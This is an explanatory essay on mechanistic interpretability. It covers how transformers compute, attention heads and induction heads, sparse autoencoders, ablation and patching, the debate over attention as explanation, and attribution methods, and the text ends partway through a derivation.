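# Can researchers explain how a large AI model does what it does?

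## What would it mean to explain how a model does something?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks work internally. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of them. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to what its developers want. The trained network has capabilities, which are things it does reliably well, such as completing a half-written computer program or putting the events of a video in order. Explaining a capability means describing the steps the network takes to get from the input to the output.

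Anyone who holds a network's weights can read every one of them, even though people call these networks black boxes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that no natural science has such good conditions for research: the observations are exact, the experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can change any number inside the network at any moment. A biologist in the same position would know the precise reactions in every cell of a body. But nobody has the procedure that the network follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers write the training program, but no one writes down the method that the trained network uses.

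Even a very small network can be hard to explain. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if necessary. A small network that learned the task from examples used a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers as combinations of waves. Although the network's weights were available all along, researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

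Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate the difficulty using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level describes a machine's task and why a given strategy suits it. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the machine uses, and the implementation level describes the physical or numerical operations that carry out those steps. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, which is a long series of matrix multiplications, but they do not know its algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues set quite a high bar for having found it. They say that understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

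### How a transformer computes its output

Most of this research concerns one type of network, the transformer, a design from 2017 that underlies nearly all of today's AI assistants. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or patches of an image. The model swaps each token for a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. This list is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, and in each layer two kinds of component read it and add something to it: first a set of attention heads, then an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Barez and colleagues write the state of the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

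h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h₀ stands for the embeddings, and Attnₖ and MLPₖ for what the heads and the MLP of layer k added. Because every component adds to the stream and none overwrites it, a researcher can split the final state into contributions and work out how far each one pushed the model towards a given output. (The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before a component reads it. For a fixed input, this is roughly multiplication by a known factor.) The contributions still depend on one another, because what a head in layer 20 adds depends on everything that layers 1 to 19 have put into the stream. This dependence causes most of the difficulty.

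Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The outputs of σ are the activations of the MLP neurons, and there are usually many more neurons than dimensions in the stream. Roughly, heads move and combine information across the text, while MLPs transform it and often add facts learned in training.

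At the last position, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the whole network again, so writing a 200-token function takes 200 passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as explaining the network that produces one set of probabilities, which excludes the larger system that samples from it, calls tools or runs it in a loop. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a computation do so for the choice of a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, such as writing code, remains hard to summarise.

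### One attention head, worked by hand

For every token position, an attention head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at other positions and then takes a weighted average of the values. Put the queries, keys and values of all positions into the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, let d be the length of a query or key, and the whole operation is

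softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dot products tend to grow with the number of dimensions, so dividing by √d keeps them in a moderate range. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. In most language models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

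Suppose a head has d = 2 and the third token of a text has the query (1, 2). The three positions it can draw on have the keys (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Position | Key | Raw score | Divided by √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1×2 + 2×0 = 2 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1×0 + 2×1 = 2 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 | 2.12 | 0.50 |

The exponentials of the divided scores are about 4.11, 4.11 and 8.34, which add up to 16.57, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. That column is the head's attention pattern at position 3. Half of the weight falls on the token itself and a quarter on each of the two before it. (Without the division by √2 the third weight would have been 0.58, so the division flattens the pattern somewhat.)

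The head uses the attention pattern to average the values at the three positions. Suppose these values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 0). Their weighted average is then about (1.76, 0.25), and one more matrix, the output matrix, converts this pair into a vector of the stream's full length, which the head adds to the stream. Different values would change this vector even if the attention pattern stayed the same, and different keys would change the proportions in which the head averages the same values.

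So a head does two separable jobs, and the algebra bears this out. Write xᵢ for the stream at position i, as a row, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for the head's query, key, value and output matrices. The raw score between positions i and j is xᵢ(W_Q W_Kᵀ)xⱼᵀ, and what position j contributes, before weighting, is xⱼ(W_V W_O). The four matrices only ever act in these two pairs. Researchers call the pair W_Q W_Kᵀ the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the pair W_V W_O the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and some way further on reaches the word "Aunt" again. The QK circuit matches the second "Aunt" with the first, so that the head attends to the word that came next, and the OV circuit carries "Sally" forward to the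 current position as a candidate for the next word. (For this to work, an earlier head must already have left a trace of "Aunt" at the position of "Sally".)

### Features, and how researchers look for them

An explanation has to refer to parts of the model. Neurons and attention heads are poor units for this, although they seem the obvious choice. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. An explanation such as "neuron 4,012 became active" therefore explains little, because the neuron becomes active for various reasons.

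Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons or stream dimensions, that represents a recognisable property of the input or output. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict that the property is present, and that changing its strength change the model's behaviour accordingly. They also warn that a direction that meets both conditions may be only one of several ways in which the model represents that property. The popular explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them.

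The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. A toy case shows what it is after. Suppose some part of a model has just two neurons, and on a given token their activity is (3, 4). One can describe this as 3 units of the first neuron and 4 of the second. But if the list of features also contains the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8), then 5 units of this one feature give exactly (3, 4) as well. The autoencoder favours the description with a single entry. It does this by minimising, over a very large sample of activity h,

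‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z is the list of feature strengths, mostly zeros, and D is the decoder that adds the features back together. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute strengths multiplied by a constant λ: in the toy case the one-feature description costs 5λ and the two-neuron description 7λ. (Without a further constraint the autoencoder could cheat by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, so designers usually fix the length of the directions at one.) Some later versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest strengths, because the penalty also makes features look weaker than they are.

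The output is a set of unlabeled directions, or features. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. To check the whole set, researchers replace the original activity with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. They can also study how features influence one another on a particular prompt and diagram the results in an attribution graph.

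All of this depends on theoretical assumptions. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at a time. If a model represents something another way, the tool will still return a list of directions.

### Watching, intervening and predicting

Suppose a researcher finds a feature or head whose activity rises whenever the input contains a person's name. The model may use it to keep track of names, but the correlation alone doesn't show that. Jin and Harrasse's seminar slides, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, distinguish three levels of evidence for such a claim.

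The associational level covers observation, which includes studying attention patterns and using probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read some property off a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Jin and Harrasse add that a simple classifier can often separate even randomly assigned labels in a space with very many dimensions, so a probe can succeed when there is nothing to find. Methods that highlight the influential parts of an input, such as words or pixels, have a related weakness because they don't explain the computation between input and output.

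At the interventional level, a researcher changes something inside the model and watches the result, usually through ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution. One could delete the output of the head in the "Aunt Sally" example and check whether the model still predicts "Sally". Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. One could run the model on a second text, about Aunt Mary, copy the same head's output from that run into the first, and see whether the prediction changes from "Sally" to "Mary".

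Patching is the more informative of the two, I think most researchers would agree, because ablation can do damage for dull reasons.

Patching is usually more informative than ablation, because ablation can harm a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to what the removed component does. Setting one head's output to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which may itself make the predictions worse. Researchers often substitute the head's average output to reduce this problem. Ablation can also make an important head look dispensable, because other components can make up for the missing one. Patching inserts activity that the model produced on a real text, so general harm is a much less likely explanation for a change from "Sally" to "Mary".

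Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from Harding (2023) for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the property by patching in activity from another input. A probe can establish only that the first criterion is met. Ablation can provide evidence about the second, and patching about the third.

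The remaining level, which the slides call counterfactual, concerns what would happen if the internal computation were different. In practice, this means predicting a case that nobody has tried. A researcher who ablates twenty heads and reports which ones mattered has made twenty observations, but one who has an explanation should also be able to predict the twenty-first result.

### Four tests of an explanation

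A proposed explanation is usually a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. Four tests help distinguish a good explanation from one that is merely plausible.

- The explanation is faithful if it reproduces what the model does. To check, researchers leave only the circuit running, fill in everything else with activity from a reference input, and measure how much of the model's performance survives.
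- It is complete if it leaves no substantial part of the behaviour to components it does not mention. Here researchers remove the circuit and keep the rest. If the model still does the task, something outside the circuit can do it too.
- It holds on new inputs if it still works on examples that played no part in finding it, such as paraphrases, longer texts or rarer cases.
- It predicts the result of an intervention if it states beforehand what a specific change inside the model will do to the output, including which wrong answer will appear.

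Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a circuit alone answers 72, and the model without the circuit answers 45. The circuit is fairly faithful, because it recovers 72/90, or 80 per cent, of the model's performance. But it is incomplete, because removing it only halves the number of correct answers, so other parts of the model must also contribute much of the capability. Researchers should also compare these results with those for the same number of randomly chosen components, since removing almost anything from a network does some harm.

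The four tests overlap with five dimensions proposed by Barez and colleagues: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Stability covers both whether an explanation holds on new inputs and whether the same finding recurs with another random seed or slightly different settings. Human interpretability is a matter of whether people who see the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who do not, which is sensible to test but expensive to measure. In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that papers often report hand-picked examples and omit failures, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. They estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, but they cite no study for that range, so it is best taken as experienced opinion.

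### What philosophers of science add

Biologists explain hearts and cells by their mechanisms, and philosophers have studied how they do it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a complex trained network much as biologists study an organism, by looking for its functional organisation: which parts matter, what each does and how they work together. They describe three activities. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what the researchers believe they have learned.

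Interpretability papers seldom attempt recomposition, but Kästner and Crook's main example shows why it is worth the effort. Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons in its early layers that respond to curves. They traced the connections back towards the input and found a circuit of about 50,000 weights across five layers, in which simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, and these combine into curves. To test the rival explanation that the neurons recognised a limited set of particular curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves and found that neither colour nor fill made a difference. Then one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, using only the explanation, and its responses closely resembled the original's.

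Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for a test that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. The description seems right, because people could hardly have chosen the weights using an explanation that merely sounded good. But the test covers only curve detection, one early part of recognising an image, in a network that is not a transformer. Nobody has manually set the weights a model would need to write code.

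Kästner and Crook's other example concerns prediction. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, will classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture does not explain it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which would lead one to expect the mistake. The example would be stronger if finding the neurons had led researchers to try the label, but Kästner and Crook's account does not make clear which came first.

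Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for faithfulness. They require explanatory faithfulness, which means that the intermediate steps of the explanation match the model's intermediate activity, layer by layer. Matching outputs, which they call behavioural faithfulness, is not enough because two procedures can reach the same answers in different ways, as the clock arithmetic showed. They also want an explanation to trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output and to make a claim that evidence could refute. Saying that a head is there "for" tracking names, like saying that a heart is for pumping blood, gives its purpose but doesn't describe the causal chain.

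Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that how closely an explanation must match the model depends on what the explanation is for. A maximally precise explanation would include a lot of noise along with the procedure, and would be no more useful than the weights themselves. A coarse explanation is enough for steering a model roughly, but not for guaranteeing that it never does a certain thing. Explanations therefore have to be judged partly by what people want from them, and a claim to have "explained" a capability is not very informative without a degree of precision and a way of measuring it.

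This work rests on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms a network learns when it really generalises beyond its training examples. Without this assumption, they argue, the whole project is intractable. They accept that a network may sometimes have memorised its answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics, in which case a perfectly faithful explanation would be a long and untidy list.

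## What does an attention pattern reveal, and what does it hide?

An attention pattern is the easiest part of a transformer to look at, because software can draw it as a heatmap that shades each word by its weight. Many of these heatmaps appear to show grammatical relationships. In BERT, an early transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, researchers found heads that connect verbs with their objects ("baked" with "cake") and others that connect pronouns with the people they refer to ("her" with "lawyer"). *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how such findings encouraged people to treat heatmaps as explanations. They assumed, usually without saying so, that if a model attended strongly to a word, the word mattered to the output.

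### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mostly used BiLSTMs, a type of network older than the transformer. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a text. Such a network has one attention pattern per input, so it should be easier to interpret than a transformer with hundreds of heads.

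If the weights explain the answer, words with high weights should also matter by other measures. Jain and Wallace measured how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input and how much it changes when the word is deleted. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention, using a statistic that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For the first measure, the statistic averaged about 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and only about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Both figures rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

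That contrast suggests the problem is that a BiLSTM's hidden state at the word "waste" also contains information about the words around it, so a high weight on that position is not quite a high weight on that word. The same problem recurs at every layer of a transformer.

Jain and Wallace also expected that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. They randomly shuffled each input's weights a hundred times, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. The model gave a review containing "what a waste of time" a score of 0.01, meaning clearly negative, while attending mainly to "waste". When they moved the attention to "was", the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. The main exceptions were discharge summaries of patients who had diabetes, where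 moving the attention changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few telltale words decide those cases.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each input separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false. And because the average review had 179 words and the output was a single number, it was unsurprising that many different weightings gave the same total.

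Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. One test fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the model to see whether it needed attention. The model hardly needed it on the two news tasks, so they dropped those tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight models from different random starting points to learn how much attention varies by chance. It varied a lot on diabetes summaries with a negative diagnosis, so a very different set of weights was less remarkable there than it had looked.

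For the third test, they trained a complete network, an adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. The adversary succeeded, though its attention weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they imposed the weights from each network on a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. If the two sets of weights were equally good explanations, they should have worked equally well in the simple model. The scores below combine precision and recall, and the best possible score is 1.

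| Task | Original model | Same model, equal weights | Simple model with the original's weights | Simple model with the adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the adversary's weights were much worse guides. The exception was anaemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original's attention, which may be why its weights worked. So the learned weights do contain information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that a trained network can reach the same predictions with quite different attention, which they said should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation in a heatmap. They distinguished faithful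 explanations from plausible ones, which make sense to people, and a heatmap can be plausible without being faithful.

Later results suggested that the disagreement had more to do with task and training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an adversary failed to produce different attention on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), adversaries were harder to find when the encoder had also learned to fill in missing words. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that heatmaps were not effective in building trust in a model.

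Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers and does not directly apply to language models with many layers of heads. For those models, researchers increasingly turned to ablation. Kadem and Zheng cite a study by Michel and colleagues that removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that removing most of them made little difference. A head can have a clear pattern and still contribute almost nothing to the model's performance.

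### Induction heads

The induction head is the clearest case of an attention head whose purpose can be read from its pattern. When a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head attends from the second A to B and makes B a more likely next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic discovered these heads in very small transformers without MLPs (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). They found them in models with two layers of attention but never in models with one.

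Induction takes two layers because it uses two heads in sequence. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward, so the position of "Sally" holds information about "Aunt". The induction head's query then matches that information. The same mechanism would work for any two tokens, but a heatmap shows only a strong weight from "Aunt" to "Sally", which might suggest that the model associates those two words.

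Because an induction head works whatever the tokens are, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, test for one by feeding the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). Suppose the sequence has 50 tokens. Position 73 repeats the 23rd token, so an induction head there attends to position 24. At position 74 it attends to position 25. It attends 49 places back throughout the repeat, which produces a diagonal stripe on the heatmap. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot be relying on word pairs it memorised in training.

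Of the two properties, the attention pattern (prefix matching) appears to be more distinctive, picking out a much clearer group of heads than copying does. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads, starting with those that copied most weakly. The model's total copying ability began to fall with the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent.

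Olsson and colleagues proposed the broader hypothesis that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens, might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens of a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by subtracting the average prediction error at the 50th token from that at the 500th. Across 34 transformers, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the team had mainly correlations and described the evidence for the broad hypothesis as medium.

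Later ablations support part of it. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect on any of the models. Artificial sequence tasks are very favourable to induction heads.

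*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Removing the function-vector heads did more damage when models had to learn a task from a few examples. The damage from removing induction heads grew with position in the text and eventually exceeded the damage from removing function-vector heads. Induction heads therefore seem important for in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues defined it, but less important for what most people mean by the term, which is learning a task from examples.

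### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Researchers usually name a head after the task they were studying when they found it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) checked how well such names describe what heads do on ordinary text. HeadVis, an Anthropic tool, shows where a head attends across a large and varied sample of text and what its QK and OV circuits respond to. The team used it to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

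One induction head works on rhyme. In a poem, it attended from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. QK attribution, which breaks an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, showed that the head had matched a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, active on "gleam", with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, active on the line break. The loose matching happened entirely in the QK circuit. The head then copied the line break as the likely next token, as every induction head does. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first items of two lists. Heads in early layers tended to match exact tokens, while those in middle layers matched more loosely.

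Another head was already known for its part in deciding when to start a new line, for which it helps to work out the width of the current one. It attends from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it does two further things. The software that cuts text into tokens splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same with long words that the software has split, such as "interpret" and "ability". When the team plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters, so this is probably a polysemantic head with three unrelated jobs. (A firmer test would be to build three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original, which nobody has done.)

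When Luger and colleagues put one year after another into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Every example they had looked at before, along with the feature pairs, had suggested that the head joins the two pieces of any year from 1000 to 1999, so someone who had read dozens of examples would have written down the wrong rule. Neither the heatmaps nor the attributions showed the limit at 1986, and the team offers no reason for it.

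Earlier research had identified the third head as one that finds the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Yet none of the texts that activate it most contain such questions. In some, the model is classifying the sentiment of a sentence, and in others it is following a dialogue between two speakers. The team's best guess is that in all these cases the head finds whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention, and copies it. As evidence, they found that features for different kinds of relevant content are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues say they are not fully convinced, because they have looked at only a handful of examples and their description is too vague to test against the rest.

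The fourth head attends mostly between names of places and people, in a pattern that at first seemed odd. From "Knicks", it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but from "Nets", the team most people associate him with, it did not. The researchers wrote more sentences to investigate. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. The head seemed to attend to the item that did not belong. The researchers then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one foreign city among them. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

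The weights show how this happens. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 would mean the same direction, and −1 the opposite). After the head converts them into a query and keys, the average is −0.47, compared with close to zero for foreign cities, so the head tends to attend less to the country's own cities. But this rule explains only part of the head's behaviour. On ordinary text, some of its attention patterns involve no places, and others connect places from the same region with no odd one out.

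One of those ordinary texts shows how a heatmap can mislead. It was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned Ivory Coast once. At "Ivory", the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". This "a" has nothing to do with Ivory Coast, so a reader of the heatmap would probably dismiss the weight as noise.

QK attribution showed that the head was responding to a feature for Zambia at the position of "a". The team traced this feature to another head, in an earlier layer, that attends from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation. That head's OV circuit writes features for Zambia into the stream at "a". The later head then reads this information about Zambia, which Ivory Coast does not match.

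To check this, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" in the text with "Zambia", and the weight on "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10, and with 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The difference is in the expected direction, but the original example was clearly extreme, and the name of the country must matter in some further way. It would also have been useful to remove the earlier head and check that the weight on "a" fell.

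An attention pattern shows which positions a head draws from, but those positions may hold information from anywhere earlier in the text. Jain and Wallace suspected this of the BiLSTM, and the induction head relies on it when it finds "Aunt" at the position of "Sally". In a deep transformer, researchers can't tell from the tokens whether a position holds information from earlier ones. Luger and colleagues add that they have examined only one pair of tokens at a time. Their method would therefore miss a rule such as "attend to X if there is one, otherwise to Y", which a head could follow by giving X a higher score.

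### Replacing heads with short programs

If people know where a head attends, they should be able to write the rule as a computer program and use it in place of the head. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried this with all 1,664 heads of BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple children's stories and gave a summary of the largest weights to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. That model wrote a Python function that takes only the text of a sentence and returns the predicted attention. Hayes and colleagues kept the better version of each function after one round of corrections based on its best and worst predictions. Producing all the functions cost about $150.

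The researchers scored the programs by intersection over union. This measure adds up the smaller of the real and predicted weights for every pair of tokens, then divides that total by the sum of the larger weights. If a token's real weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, a program that puts all the weight on the third position scores 0.50/1.50, or 33 per cent, while one that spreads the weight equally scores 0.83/1.17, or 71 per cent. A program that has captured very little can therefore score fairly high if the real pattern is flat.

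For each head, Hayes and colleagues then searched the whole collection of programs for the best match. The average score was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 for TinyLlama and 79 for Llama-3B, although an appendix to the paper gives 61 for GPT-2 and 67 for TinyLlama. The best match was a program written for a different head in 95.8 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama. This casts doubt on the idea that one can describe a head's rule by looking at its patterns, since the program the language model wrote from those patterns usually fit the head worse than a program written for another head.

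In a more demanding test, Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' attention patterns with those produced by the programs, starting with the best-matched heads, and measured the models' accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks of science and common-sense questions. They could do this for 30 to 40 per cent of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy. They conclude that their method captures the role of these heads almost completely.

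I would not go that far, and their own comparison shows why.

 

When Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads, accuracy stayed nearly the same as with the programs until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. For these two models, the result mostly shows that the benchmarks do not depend on those heads. Many of them attend mainly to the first token regardless of content, and such heads often contribute little. The benchmarks also can't reliably detect small changes in accuracy, because the study used only 200 questions from each, which leaves a margin of error of several percentage points.

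The better evidence comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on the children's stories. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs raised perplexity less than deleting the heads did at every level tested, so they must have preserved something useful. Programs of the wrong type increased perplexity more than tenfold when they replaced only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads.

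The programs fitted a substantial share of heads poorly, scoring below 60 per cent, and Hayes and colleagues blame these poor fits for the loss of accuracy when they replaced more heads. BERT's heads fitted worst, perhaps because they can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. In GPT-2, the early layers were harder to match than the late ones. In Llama-3B, the programs often had the right general type but missed the particular variant.

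Some heads may be hard to approximate with programs for a more basic reason. The programs take only the text as input, while a real head reads the residual stream, which includes everything that earlier heads have written there. To predict the weight from "Ivory" to "a", a program would have to infer from the text that another head had already copied Zambia to that position. Even a perfect program would replace only the attention pattern. In these experiments, the model's own OV circuits still determined what each head copied.

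## How can researchers find out why a head attends where it does?

To explain the attention weight from "Ivory" to "a", Luger and colleagues had to find out which features the head had matched. The first attribution graphs did not include this step.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Each node of an attribution graph is a feature active at one token position, except the last nodes, which are the scores of possible next tokens. Each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer. A researcher reads the graph backwards, from the token the model produced to the features that raised its score, and from those to the features that activated them.

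The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but take an MLP's input and predict its output. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP in the graph. The part of the MLP's output that it fails to predict becomes an error node, which influences other nodes but has no interpretation.

An edge has a definite size only if the influence is linear, so that a feature twice as strong contributes twice as much. A feature can change the values that a head averages, but it can also change the attention pattern through the softmax, which is not linear. Researchers at Anthropic therefore ran the model on the prompt, recorded all its attention patterns and treated the recorded weights as constants, so that each head only multiplies by constants and adds, which is linear.

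Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) show the problem with this simplification in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Claude Haiku 3.5 completes the "Aunt Sally" prompt with "Sally", and the original graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the score for "Sally" at the end. This edge showed that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there. The graph also added up the contributions of all heads and chains of heads, so it did not show which of them had carried the name. Kamath and colleagues concede that these omissions made the graphs useless for many prompts.

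Multiple-choice questions are an even clearer case. *Progress on Attention*, an earlier Anthropic report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, points out that the model has to attend to one of the options and that all the interesting logic is in this choice. A graph with frozen attention treats the choice as fixed, so it doesn't explain it.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

QK attribution fills the gap by applying ordinary algebra to the head's raw score. The score between positions i and j is xᵢMxⱼᵀ, where M stands for W_Q W_Kᵀ. This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either stream as long as the other stays the same. A sparse autoencoder trained on that layer's residual stream rewrites both streams as sums:

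xᵢ = Σₐ αₐvₐ + b + eᵢ

xⱼ = Σ_c β_c v_c + b + eⱼ

Here αₐ and β_c are the strengths of the features at the two positions, vₐ and v_c are their directions, b is a constant that the autoencoder always adds, and e is whatever it failed to reconstruct. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

score = Σₐ Σ_c αₐβ_c(vₐMv_cᵀ) + terms that contain b or e

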